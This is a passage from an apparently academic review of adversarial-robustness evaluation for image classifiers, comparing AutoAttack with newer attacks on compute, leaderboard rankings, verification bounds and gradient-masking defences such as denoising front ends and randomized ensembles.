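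The same results contain what is almost certainly a misprint at the larger budget of 16/255, where GAMA appears to beat AutoAttack by 1.72 points on a defence called ExAT+PGD (17.81% to 19.53%). The next row, ExAT+AWP, has 20.04% under GAMA and 16.67% under AutoAttack. Swapping the two AutoAttack figures would make AutoAttack stronger on both defences by about the usual margin. A slip like this is ten or twenty times larger than the usual gaps, so a surprising result on one model is worth checking against the neighbouring rows.

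These outside tests leave out most of the attacks with the best records (A3, LAFEAT, MAMA, CR and MALT), so they are evidence against replacing AutoAttack with MD-MT but provide little evidence about the other attacks.

### Whether the order of a leaderboard changes

A stronger attack lowers every model's robust accuracy, but two neighbours on a leaderboard change places only if the higher-ranked model loses more points than the other and the extra loss is larger than the original difference between their scores. If an attack lowered every model's score by exactly 0.1 points, the order would stay the same.

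Most neighbouring models are too far apart for this to happen. The CIFAR-10 list on the code page, which Croce and Hein stopped updating in 2021 in favour of RobustBench, has 44 models. The median gap between neighbours is 0.57 points, and only 7 of the 43 gaps are under 0.1 points. CR also left the order of three later CIFAR-10 leaders unchanged, which were 1.63 and 0.49 points apart under AutoAttack.

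Liu and colleagues allow a broader comparison, listing both attacks' results for 35 CIFAR-10 and 12 CIFAR-100 models. Ranking the models on each dataset by A3 instead of AutoAttack reverses one of the 45 neighbouring pairs. The model RLPE leads Geometry by 59.66% to 59.64% under AutoAttack but trails it by 59.51% to 59.53% under A3. Each difference is two images, so a new seed might well reverse the pair again.

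CR would move Geometry further down. It lowers the model's accuracy to about 59.1%, 0.52 points below AutoAttack's result. That is also below the 59.42% that A3 leaves on the model by Carmon and colleagues, which AutoAttack ranks one place below Geometry. But this comparison mixes results from two attacks, and CR might lower the Carmon model's accuracy as well.

Models with misleading gradients change rank more easily when the attack changes. AutoAttack ranks three such defences in the order Feature Scatter (36.65%), Bilateral (36.61%) and Interpolation (36.46%). The MD ensemble reverses that order, with Interpolation at 36.55%, Bilateral at 36.48% and Feature Scatter at 36.25%. LAFEAT puts Feature Scatter back above Interpolation, by 36.02% to 35.24%. These defences are near the bottom of the list, where a change of order matters least.

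Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to a better attack. On the code page, MMA is one place below a model by Shafahi and colleagues, with 41.44% against 41.47%. MMA's later AutoAttack figure of 41.51% would put it ahead.

The largest shift comes from the perturbation budget. The list ranks TRADES by a test at 0.031, the budget its designers used, while most of the other models face 8/255 (about 0.0314), a difference of a tenth of one brightness level. TRADES has a robust accuracy of 53.08% on the list, just above the 52.84% of the model by Qin and colleagues. When Ma and colleagues ran AutoAttack on TRADES at the full 8/255, its accuracy was 52.54%, which would put it below Qin's model. That drop of 0.54 points is more than five times the gap that LAFEAT found on TRADES at the smaller budget.

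## Whether the comparisons used equal compute

In most of these comparisons, one attack used far more compute than the other. AutoAttack usually used more, so a lack of compute doesn't explain its losses. LAFEAT, however, took more gradient steps than AutoAttack. In some papers, the simpler baselines also ran for only 100 iterations, which exaggerates the new attack's lead over them.

### Units of cost

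Papers measure an attack's compute in iterations, forward passes, backward passes or hours. Some attacks also need training or a search before they start, and papers often leave that compute out of the total.

Iterations are the least reliable unit of compute, because the computation in each one depends on the attack. An iteration of PGD takes one forward and one backward pass. FAB and A3 make about two forward passes for each backward pass, and Square Attack makes only forward passes. A multi-targeted attack repeats its iterations for every target. For example, the attack sequence that Mao, Chen and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* has two multi-targeted attacks, of 50 and 25 steps, and a 125-step attack on the margin loss. These add up to 200 steps, but the multi-targeted attacks run once for each of nine targets, so the sequence takes 9 × (50 + 25) + 125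 = 800 gradient computations, which is the number they report.

In practice, evaluators care about running time, but it depends on the code, the hardware and the model. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran two attacks on ImageNet models that each made about 1,000 forward passes per image. One took 334 seconds and the other, from a different software library, took 1,294 seconds. Pan and colleagues report that AutoAttack needed 114.6 hours on one graphics processor for the top CIFAR-10 model and 177.0 hours for the runner-up, although it made slightly fewer passes on the runner-up.

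Counting passes avoids most of these problems. A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, so $F$ forward and $B$ backward passes cost about

$$F + 2B$$

forward passes. On an image that it never breaks, AutoAttack makes about 7,800 forward passes (1,000 in APGD, 1,800 in FAB and 5,000 in Square Attack) and 1,900 backward passes, for a weighted cost of 11,600. PMA's 100 steps cost 300, or 2.6% of that, and the 1,000 steps of PMA+ cost 3,000, or 26%. Xie and colleagues measured running times of about 3% and a quarter of AutoAttack's, so the weighting seems realistic.

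### Adaptive Auto Attack on one model

Liu and colleagues counted forward and backward passes for all 47 models in the main A3 experiment. The most robust model was a large CIFAR-10 network called ULAT WRN-70-16. AutoAttack made 51.20 million forward and 12.90 million backward passes on the 10,000 test images for this model, while A3 made 4.49 million and 2.20 million. The table gives the averages per test image.

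| Unit | AutoAttack | A3 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 5,120 | 449 | 11.4 times |
| Backward passes | 1,290 | 220 | 5.9 times |
| Weighted cost | 7,700 | 889 | 8.7 times |
| Forward passes, without Square Attack | about 1,830 | 449 | 4.1 times |
| Weighted cost, without Square Attack | about 4,410 | 889 | 5.0 times |

The reduction in compute on the same model ranges from 4.1 to 11.4 times, mostly because of Square Attack. AutoAttack failed to break 65.88% of the images, and Square Attack used 5,000 forward passes on each of these. That is an average of 3,294 per test image (0.6588 × 5,000), or 64% of AutoAttack's forward passes.

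Square Attack's passes achieve almost nothing on an ordinary adversarially trained model. They guard against gradient masking, and they proved useful on the model by Xiao and colleagues. A3 has no gradient-free component, so part of its compute saving comes from omitting this safeguard. An evaluator who already knows that a model's gradients are reliable could save about 43% of AutoAttack's weighted compute by switching Square Attack off.

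### Why the saving shrinks on some models

Liu and colleagues report that their attack used on average 10.4 times fewer forward passes and 5.4 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack. On 30 of their 35 CIFAR-10 models, it used between 11.4 and 11.9 times fewer forward passes. This ratio varies so little because both attacks spend most of their passes on images they fail to break, so their totals rise and fall together.

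Savings were much smaller on four models with misleading gradients, as these passes per test image show.

| Defence | AutoAttack, forward | A3, forward | Saving | AutoAttack, backward | A3, backward | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Scatter | 3,000 | 1,102 | 2.72 | 820 | 544 | 1.51 |
| Interpolation | 3,000 | 1,121 | 2.64 | 850 | 552 | 1.54 |
| Sensible | 2,820 | 1,066 | 2.65 | 780 | 525 | 1.49 |
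| Regularization | 310 | 224 | 1.38 | 230 | 109 | 2.11 |

AutoAttack used less compute on Feature Scatter than on ULAT because it had fewer unbroken images to attack, but A3's compute more than doubled. The 12 restarts in A3's published schedule allow at most 254 gradient steps per test image, even if the attack breaks nothing. A3 made 544 backward passes per image on Feature Scatter, so it must have continued well beyond that schedule.

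Regularization is different because AutoAttack's gradient attacks broke nearly every image and left few for Square Attack. A3 therefore saved more backward passes than forward ones.

These four are among the six models where A3's lead in robust accuracy was largest. On the other two, CNL and MMA, A3 still used 11.9 and 10.5 times fewer forward passes.

### The 38-fold saving of constraint relaxation

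Pan and colleagues report even larger savings for CR, which needed an average of 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack over 105 models. For forward passes, the reduction was 46.0 times on CIFAR-10, 31.2 on ImageNet and 27.1 on CIFAR-100. On the ULAT network, they counted 5,055 forward and 1,253 backward passes per image for AutoAttack, compared with 117 and 71 for CR. Their AutoAttack counts are within 3% of Liu and colleagues' figures.

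AutoAttack's strongest component uses less compute than the whole ensemble, so it is a harder baseline for a single attack to beat on compute. Pan and colleagues also ran each component alone on two CIFAR-10 models, and these are the results for one of them.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Forward passes per image | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 67.73 | 5,344 | 1,322 |
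| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.78 | 649 | 642 |
| FAB | 68.26 | 1,299 | 639 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.36 | 378 | 378 |
| Square Attack | 74.05 | 3,873 | 0 |
| CR | 67.55 | 104 | 62 |

Targeted DLR, one component of the ensemble, came within five images of the full ensemble's result with about an eighth of the forward passes. CR used 6.2 times fewer forward passes and 10.4 times fewer backward passes than targeted DLR alone, compared with 51.4 and 21.3 times fewer than the full ensemble. CR still did better than targeted DLR on both accuracy and compute.

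The cross-entropy row overstates how much compute that component uses within AutoAttack. AutoAttack runs it once for 100 iterations, so 378 passes per image means that Pan and colleagues ran it with several restarts. They conclude that CR is several times faster than AutoAttack's fastest component, but a single run of that component would use about as much compute as CR.

CR's counts are also hard to reconcile with its published algorithm, which takes 150 gradient steps towards each target unless it succeeds earlier. CR left 65.74% of the images unbroken on the ULAT network, so one target would require at least 0.6574 × 150 = 99 backward passes per test image on average. Two targets would require 197, but Pan and colleagues list 71. Their program may give up early on some images, or the count may leave out some steps. At 197 passes, CR would use about 6 times fewer backward passes than AutoAttack,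 instead of 17.6 times fewer. CR probably uses much less compute than AutoAttack either way, but the 38-fold figure needs an independent count.

### Budgets of the other attacks

For most other attacks, the published settings at least determine how many gradient steps an unbroken image receives. The figures in the table are for CIFAR-10, except MALT's, which is for datasets with more classes.

| Attack | Gradient steps on an unbroken image | Training or search beforehand |
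|---|---|---|
| PMA and MD | 100 | none |
| ACG | 500 | none |
| A3 | up to 609 in the published schedule | none |
| Composite Adversarial Attacks | 800 | a search taking 3 GPU-days |
| AutoAE | at most 1,000 | a search taking about half as many GPU-hours |
| MALT | about 1,000 | none |
| AutoAttack | 1,900, plus 5,000 queries | none |
| MAMA | 2,000 | training one optimizer for all models |
| LAFEAT | 6,000 | training heads for each model |

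Whether MAMA used more compute than AutoAttack depends on the unit. It took slightly more gradient steps, but its weighted compute was 6,000, compared with 11,600 for AutoAttack. LAFEAT used more compute than AutoAttack by either measure, with a weighted total of about 18,000. Extra attempts could therefore explain some of its lead on ordinary models, which was at most 0.17 points. They are less likely to explain its much larger lead on Interpolation, since the long version of LAFEAT gained so little from its extra iterations.

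Training and search time matters less when an evaluator can reuse the resulting attack on many models. If preparation takes $T$ hours and the attack then saves $s$ hours per model, the time saved equals the preparation time after $T/s$ models. Suppose that AutoAttack takes 10 hours per model and a searched attack takes 2. The time saved then makes up for a 72-hour search after nine models. If every model needs its own 72-hour search, the searched attack never saves time overall.

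Mao and colleagues searched for an attack sequence on a single model and reused it on seven defences. It beat AutoAttack on all seven, lowering robust accuracy by a further 0.07 to 0.68 points. Searching again for each defence lowered it by about another 0.1 points on average, a small gain for the extra computation. They do not report how much computation these separate searches took.

### Advantages on both sides

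AutoAttack's larger budget makes the wins of A3, CR and MALT more convincing. An attack that breaks more images with a tenth of the passes must be searching better, at least on those images. But AutoAttack's budget wasn't chosen to be optimal. Croce and Hein describe it as similar to the average used to evaluate the defences they studied, and they kept the settings fixed. AutoAttack could therefore look inefficient just because it runs so many extra passes as a precaution.

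When Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack 100 times, it broke eight of the 18 images that only CR had broken before, and failed on the other ten every time. Counting only those images, a hundredfold increase in AutoAttack's compute would therefore have removed less than half of CR's 18-image lead on this model.

The simpler baselines often had too little compute for an equal comparison. In the main A3 experiment, PGD and ODI each got 100 iterations per image, while A3 averaged 220 backward passes on ULAT and used far more on some images. Yang and colleagues later ran ODI for 2,000 steps in their tests of MAMA, which allows a rough comparison on four models.

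| Defence | ODI, 100 iterations | ODI, 2,000 steps | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 60.23 | 60.10 | 59.98 |
| HYDRA | 57.60 | 57.24 | 57.06 |
| Pre-training | 55.32 | 54.96 | 54.76 |
| TRADES | 53.31 | 53.09 | 53.01 |

The longer ODI runs removed more than half of A3's lead on all four models. The two groups may have used different step sizes, so the extra steps may not explain the whole change. A3 was still stronger with far fewer steps, but its lead over the short ODI runs is a poor measure of what its new parts contribute.

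Designers may also tune an attack to the public models on which they later test it. Liu and colleagues based A3's two rules on statistics from 16 defences, 15 of which reappear among the 35 CIFAR-10 models in the main experiment. This overlap could make A3 look stronger than it would on new defences, though the adversarial examples it found are still valid. A3's wins on all 12 CIFAR-100 models and on the competition's hidden models suggest that the effect is small. AutoAttack's designers could also study public defences, but only those available by 2020.

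Liu and colleagues, who developed AutoAE, guarded against this better. They built their two ensembles on models that ranked only 49th and 14th on their respective leaderboards, then tested the ensembles on 45 leading defences. For all 20 CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ test, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAE than under AutoAttack, with a median gap of about 0.06 points.

They also built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model and report that it lowered robust accuracy from 66.53% to 46.3%. This result is probably a mistake. If correct, it would be by far the largest AutoAttack error on an ordinary model, yet the ensemble uses familiar attacks and only 664 iterations. In 2025, Pan and colleagues still listed 66.56% as the model's best known figure, and CR reached 66.51%.

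### Accuracy plotted against passes

A fair test would plot robust accuracy against the number of passes for every attack, with forward and backward passes shown separately. AutoAttack would need several curves: the standard version, one with more restarts, one without Square Attack, and one for the targeted DLR component alone. The PGD and ODI curves would have to extend to the same number of passes. The models should be new to the developers of every attack, and repeated runs would show how much each curve varies. The compute used for training and search could be listed separately, since it depends on how many models an evaluator tests.

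With such curves, a reader could see which attack is strongest at any compute budget. They would also show whether an attack that reaches a lower final accuracy starts slowly, and whether one that starts fast plateaus early.

The A3 paper comes fairly close to an equal-compute comparison. On four defences, Liu and colleagues plot the share of unbroken images against the number of forward and backward passes for AutoAttack, A3, and A3 without its rule for dropping images. AutoAttack needed more passes than either version of A3 to reach the same accuracy on all four. The plots include AutoAttack only at its standard settings, not without Square Attack or with extra restarts, so they don't compare A3 with the best use of AutoAttack's components.

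Mao and colleagues plot robust accuracy against gradient computations for many attacks on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Their composite attack has one of the best combinations of the two, and they describe it as six times faster than AutoAttack. That factor matches the counts they list, 800 for their attack and 4,850 for AutoAttack. But AutoAttack's standard settings allow at most 1,900 gradient iterations per image, which would make their attack only 2.4 times faster. The 4,850 figure may include some of Square Attack's queries or come from different settings.

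The AutoAE paper has a similar plot, also for one model, and builds the idea of a curve into its method. If $Q(t)$ is the share of images broken after $t$ iterations, the cost that AutoAE tries to minimise is

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \bigl(1 - Q(t)\bigr),$$

the area under the curve of unbroken images. An ensemble that breaks easy images early has a lower cost than one that breaks the same images late. Liu and colleagues prove that AutoAE's success rate on the model and images used to build it is at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best possible rate for the same number of iterations. This is much too loose to settle arguments about 0.1 points. The proof also assumes that the candidate attacks are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover attacks outside that set.

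AttackBench enforces equal budgets most strictly. Cinà and colleagues allow each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and wrap the model in a program that counts them. Once an attack reaches the limit, the program returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no further progress. The program also keeps the best adversarial example found so far, even if the attack would have discarded it.

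The benchmark then measures robust accuracy over a whole range of perturbation sizes. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy on unperturbed images and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest size at which the combined attacks break every image. If $A$ is the area under one attack's accuracy curve up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $A^*$ is the area for the best result that any attack found on each image, the attack's score is

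$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

A score of 100% means that no other attack found a smaller successful perturbation for any image. On CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and untargeted APGD 97.5%, ahead of all the other attacks tested. Targeted APGD also came first on ImageNet, with 99.2%. So APGD, AutoAttack's main component, is strong for the compute it uses, at least compared with the older methods in the benchmark.

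AttackBench doesn't include the full AutoAttack ensemble, Square Attack or the newer attacks reported to beat AutoAttack. Its limit of 2,000 passes would stop AutoAttack before it finished on any image it didn't break early. AttackBench's score covers many perturbation sizes, so a lead of 0.1 points at 8/255 would hardly affect it. Because APGD works at one size at a time, the benchmark divides the 2,000 passes among ten sizes, leaving about 100 iterations for each.

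With so few iterations, how an attack divides them can decide the result. Cinà and colleagues traced APGD's very low score in one library, under the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes), to a default setting of five restarts instead of one. The extra restarts used up the passes before the attack could try smaller perturbations. An equal limit on passes therefore doesn't make a comparison fair if an attack's default settings were chosen for a much larger budget.

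## What small gaps show about AutoAttack's accuracy

A3, LAFEAT, MAMA, CR and MALT all beat AutoAttack on most of the ordinary models that their inventors tested, but typically by only about 0.1 percentage points. These small gaps can be read as evidence that AutoAttack's figure is close to a model's true robust accuracy. This reading assumes that many groups have attacked the same models with differently designed methods and lowered the figure only slightly, and that at least one of those methods would have found a large gap if the true accuracy were far below AutoAttack's figure.

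The small gaps alone don't establish either premise, because each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bounds can be close together while all being too high. If a model's true robust accuracy were 40%, AutoAttack could give 60.0%, A3 59.9% and CR 59.9%, and all three would be valid upper bounds.

### How different the attacks are

All five attacks backpropagate through the model to get a gradient, then use it to move the image in steps. MAMA feeds the gradient to a learned optimizer, and LAFEAT adds gradients from an inner layer. A3 and MAMA both build on ODI's starting points, and MALT is AutoAttack's targeted DLR component with a new list of targets. If a model's gradients lead away from an adversarial example, all five may miss it, although LAFEAT has a better chance of finding it than the others.

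The overlap between two attacks can't rule out a shared blind spot. Ecologists use a formula to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. Applied to attacks, it uses the number of images that only the first breaks ($b$), that only the second breaks ($c$) and that both break ($m$). If the attacks succeed independently, the expected number of breakable images that both miss is

$$\frac{b\,c}{m}.$$

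On one of the two CIFAR-10 models for which Pan and colleagues counted the overlap, CR alone broke 15 images, AutoAttack alone broke 5 and both broke about 2,500. From these counts, the formula estimates that the two attacks together missed 0.03 images, or effectively none. The estimate would be the same even if the model had another 1,000 images whose adversarial examples neither attack could ever reach, because those images would not change any of the three counts.

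The formula wrongly assumes that an attack has the same chance of success on every breakable image. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack 100 times and showed that the chance varies between these images.

Square Attack is a more independent check because it uses no gradients. On ordinary models it breaks almost nothing that AutoAttack's gradient attacks missed, which is good evidence against severe gradient masking. But it is weak evidence about the hardest images, because on one of Pan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models, Square Attack run by itself missed at least 650 images that CR broke.

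Gradients should also work well on adversarially trained models. Croce and colleagues found that robust networks are much smoother than ordinarily trained ones with the same architecture, so a gradient should stay useful farther from the point where it is computed. They also found that most models trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness are underconfident, which should keep the cross-entropy gradient from vanishing. MMA was the only overconfident robust model in that comparison, and A3's lead over AutoAttack on it was unusually large.

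### Proofs on small networks

A complete verifier provides evidence that doesn't depend on attacks agreeing, because given enough time it either finds an adversarial example for an image or proves that none exists. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes for networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so such a network becomes linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed.

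The verifier searches for the smallest lead that the correct class can have over a wrong class within the perturbation budget. It uses a simplified version of the network to calculate a lower bound on this lead, and if the bound is positive, the proof is complete. An attack finds a lead that an actual input produces, and if that lead is negative, the input is an adversarial example. If neither happens, the verifier splits a ReLU into its positive and negative cases and repeats the calculation for each.

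Suppose that an image has a single pixel $x$ between −1 and 1 and that the correct class's lead is

$$1.2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

| Part of the allowed region | Guaranteed minimum | Lowest lead an attack finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, each ReLU bounded separately | −0.8 | 0.2 | undecided |
| $x \ge 0$, where the second ReLU is off | 0.2 | 0.2 | proved |
| $x \le 0$, where the first ReLU is off | 0.2 | 0.2 | proved |

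The first bound is too low because it is calculated as if both ReLUs could reach 1 at once, which no value of $x$ allows. Splitting the region removes this case and proves that the image is robust. If the constant were 0.9 instead of 1.2, an attack at $x = 1$ would find a lead of −0.1, which would show without any splitting that the image is not robust.

A verifier usually has a time limit, so some images remain undecided. With $P$ images proved robust and $U$ undecided out of $N$, the true robust accuracy lies between two bounds:

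$$\frac{P}{N} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{P+U}{N}.$$

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes one model with both an upper and a lower bound on its robust accuracy, a five-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained to be easy to verify. *Initial Query*, a test prompt for language models on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in about 2024. It lists the network's accuracy as 44.73% on unperturbed images and 32.64% under AutoAttack, with a proven minimum of 32.24%. AutoAttack's error on this network is therefore at most 0.40 points, or 40 of the 10,000 test images, and could be zero.

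This is the best evidence here that a small gap can mean a small error, because no undiscovered attack could overturn it. But it covers only one network, and the bounds are too far apart to distinguish an error of 0.1 points from one of 0.4. Training for verification probably also made the network easier to attack accurately, since it favours networks whose outputs are easy to bound over the whole allowed region. That training also reduced clean accuracy to less than half that of the leading CIFAR-10 models.

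Complete verification is infeasible for large networks because it has too many cases to check. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that the maximum number of linear regions grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Fifty ReLUs of undetermined sign allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about $10^{15}$, and a WideResNet-28-10 has around two million ReLUs. Good bounds let a verifier skip most combinations, but the bounds loosen as errors build up across layers. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, names better scaling as the main research goal for complete verification.

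Even networks trained with verification in mind can take a long time to verify. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) allowed 1,800 seconds per property and stopped early when a timeout looked likely. At one property per image, 1,000 images that all used the full limit would take 500 hours. The verifier relied on repeated runs of a gradient attack with momentum to find adversarial examples, so when it runs out of time, its upper bound is no more trustworthy than an ordinary attack's.

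Branch and bound can also guide an attack. If the guaranteed minimum is positive in one part of the allowed region, the attacker can ignore that part and search where an adversarial example may still exist. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, an ICML paper cited in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025), presents one such attack. Unlike the attacks in earlier sections, this kind of search uses bounds that cover whole regions, which can lead it past a point where a gradient attack would get stuck. On a very large network, however, loose bounds would rule out almost no regions and provide little guidance. We therefore expect this approach to be most useful on networks where verification already works fairly well.

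### Thirteen defences broken by hand

The detection premise has a poor record on unusual defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) studied thirteen defences published at three leading machine-learning conferences, and its hand-designed attacks greatly lowered the accuracy of all thirteen. Nearly all of the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

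Tramèr and colleagues mostly used ordinary gradient descent with a loss that suited the defence, and they needed no new optimization methods. Their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This weakens the diversity premise, since A3, MAMA, CR and MALT differ mainly in how they search, not in how they treat a particular defence.

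One recurring mistake was an inconsistent loss, which can be high even when the attack has failed. Even a perfect optimizer would fail with such a loss, so any number of attacks that used it could give the same wrong robustness estimate. This shouldn't happen with the margin loss on an ordinary classifier, because that loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. But it can happen if the defence also rejects suspicious inputs or adds dummy classes, as DUCAT does.

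Other defences make the search harder. The model by Xiao and colleagues uses k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), which keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero. With $k = 1$, the values (3.0, 2.9) become (3.0, 0), but raising the second value by 0.2 produces (0, 3.1). The gradient before the jump contains no information about what happens after it. According to the leaderboard's note on this defence, Tramèr and colleagues reduced an adversarially trained k-WTA network to 0.16% robust accuracy, though this was not the network on the leaderboard.

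Similar failures have continued since AutoAttack became standard. A defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere had high but believable robust accuracy under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) used an adaptive attack to lower that accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, and attributed the earlier result to gradient masking.

### A front end that hides the gradient

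Much larger errors are possible even without a component as unusual as k-WTA. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, placed a small denoising network in front of an existing classifier. This front end was fully differentiable. It used standard convolutional layers and a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and trained only the front end on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and at a tiny learning rate of about $10^{-6}$.

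The training left accuracy on unperturbed images almost unchanged but made gradient attacks nearly useless. The front end barely changes the image, and Boytsov and colleagues used this to get around the problem. One of their attacks takes its gradients from the classifier alone. Another creates adversarial examples for the classifier alone, then gives them to the complete model. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

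| Classifier behind the front end | No attack | AutoAttack's gradient attacks | With Square Attack | Attack that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, ordinary training | 91 | 75 | about 1 | 0 |
| One, adversarially trained at 2/255 | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| One, adversarially trained at 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.6 | 60.8 | 43.6 |
| Random choice of three, trained at 2/255 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |
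| Random choice of three, trained at 8/255 | 84.8 | 82.2 | 80.2 | 45.2 |

Without Square Attack, AutoAttack's figure for the first model would have been 75 points too high. Square Attack was much less effective once the classifier had been adversarially trained, and AutoAttack's figures for the next two models are at least 25.8 and 17.2 points too high. These estimates come from 500 images and have an uncertainty of about four points at the 99% level, so sampling can't explain the errors.

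The last two rows use a randomized ensemble, which picks one of three models each time it receives an image. Square Attack keeps a random change if the loss improves, but here the loss can also change because the ensemble picked a different model. Even without front ends, Square Attack left 76% accuracy on a randomized ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s, while PGD left 2%. The front end therefore defeats the gradient attacks while the randomness defeats Square Attack, and together they produced the 72.6-point error in the fourth row.

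Boytsov and colleagues checked that gradient masking was the cause. As they increased the perturbation budget, accuracy fell much more slowly than on ordinary adversarially trained models. It stayed above zero even when the budget allowed the attacker to replace the image with any other, so the attack was clearly failing. An attack that estimated gradients from the model's outputs was often stronger than one that used the real gradients. Real gradients worked better on ordinary adversarially trained networks, where one ResNet-18 kept 53% accuracy under estimated gradients and 42% under real ones.

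The 2025 revision by Boytsov and colleagues keeps the 90.8% and 18.2% figures but is more direct about its aim of exposing weaknesses in AutoAttack. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but the single models meet its design restrictions, so they are a more serious problem.

### Warning flags and admission rules

Croce and colleagues added a warning to AutoAttack for cases like these single models. It appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. A search without gradients shouldn't do much better than one with them, so such an improvement suggests masking. Square Attack's improvement was 51.4 points on the front-end model trained at 2/255 and 21.8 on the one trained at 8/255. The warning means evaluators shouldn't trust AutoAttack's figure, but it doesn't correct the figure.

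The warning can't reveal a failure that also affects Square Attack. It also can't appear in AutoAttack's separate version for randomized models, which leaves out Square Attack. When a user runs the standard version on a randomized model, AutoAttack prints a different warning that recommends switching versions. Boytsov and colleagues call this second warning easy to miss and say they missed the problem themselves at first.

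RobustBench's three admission rules exclude models on which no standard attack is reliable. If a model's gradients are zero, for example because it rounds its inputs, only attacks that rely on its outputs will work, and these are usually weaker. Randomness makes gradients noisy and robust accuracy harder to define, because the same image can get different predictions. An optimization loop at prediction time makes backpropagation difficult or very computationally intensive. Evaluators can attack all these models, but Croce and colleagues argue that each one needs a specially designed attack.

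A new entry also needs a public paper and a copy of the model, so the maintainers can run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list an entry without the model, but they mark it as unverified.

RobustBench's maintainers have become slightly more cautious about what their restrictions on models achieve. In 2020, they argued on the project's website that these restrictions made it possible to estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks. In a later description of the project, Croce and colleagues changed this to "mostly without adaptive attacks".

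### What outside evaluations have found

In the 2020 copy of the leaderboard, outside evaluations beat AutoAttack on five CIFAR-10 entries, by 0.01 to 0.06 points. In the 2024 copy, they beat it on 14 of 95 entries, and the leaderboard lists the lower of the two figures as the "best known" robust accuracy.

| CIFAR-10 entries | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference | Evaluation behind the lower figure |
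|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models by Gowal, Rebuffi and their colleagues | 56.86 to 66.58 | 56.82 to 66.56 | 0.01 to 0.13 | AutoAttack with an added multi-targeted attack |
| MixedNUTS | 70.08 | 69.71 | 0.37 | An adaptive AutoAttack by the designers |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | 7.08 | AutoAttack with examples made for another model |
| k-WTA | 18.50 | 7.40 | 11.10 | APGD, and Square Attack with 30 restarts |

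The median difference in the first row is 0.04 points, as expected from the small-gap argument. The networks in that row are adversarially trained and have standard designs. MixedNUTS combines two classifiers, as does the Mixing model, for which AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy was at least 0.99 points too high.

Only the last two entries have the leaderboard's mark for a potentially unreliable evaluation. 61 entries, including MixedNUTS, don't have it, and we don't know whether the other 32 do. Those 32 include Interpolation, Feature Scatter, Sensible and Regularization, where LAFEAT had some of its largest leads, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether the mark would have appeared for those errors.

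"Best known" also means the lowest figure the maintainers have listed, which may not be the lowest published. AWP still has 60.04% in both columns, although four attacks have gone below 60%. An entry with identical figures in both columns may have had no outside evaluation.

Stable Neural ODE shows how an added component can make AutoAttack overestimate robustness. It took one of Rebuffi and colleagues' networks and added a block that solves a differential equation, which raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.58% to 71.28%. But adversarial examples made for the original network reduced the new one's accuracy to 64.20%. Most or all of the apparent improvement was therefore false, and the new network may even be less robust than the original.

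MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network by suppressing small variations in its internal features, is probably the most direct counterexample to the argument that small gaps show AutoAttack is accurate. Pan and colleagues' second-ranked CIFAR-10 model had 72.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the same figure that MeanSparse's designers reported for their version of RaWideResNet-70-16. CR lowered this by only 0.23 points, to 71.85%. However, the later RobustBench list gives that MeanSparse model a robust accuracy of 68.94%. If Pan and colleagues tested the same model, CR and AutoAttack nearly agreed, but both overestimated its robust accuracy by about three points.

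The list doesn't name the attack that produced the 68.94%. Gradient masking is a plausible cause, because an operation that removes small variations also tends to remove their gradients. The original RaWideResNet-70-16 has 71.07%, so here too the modification seemed to add robustness under AutoAttack, but the modified model scored below the original under a stronger evaluation.

### Where the argument holds

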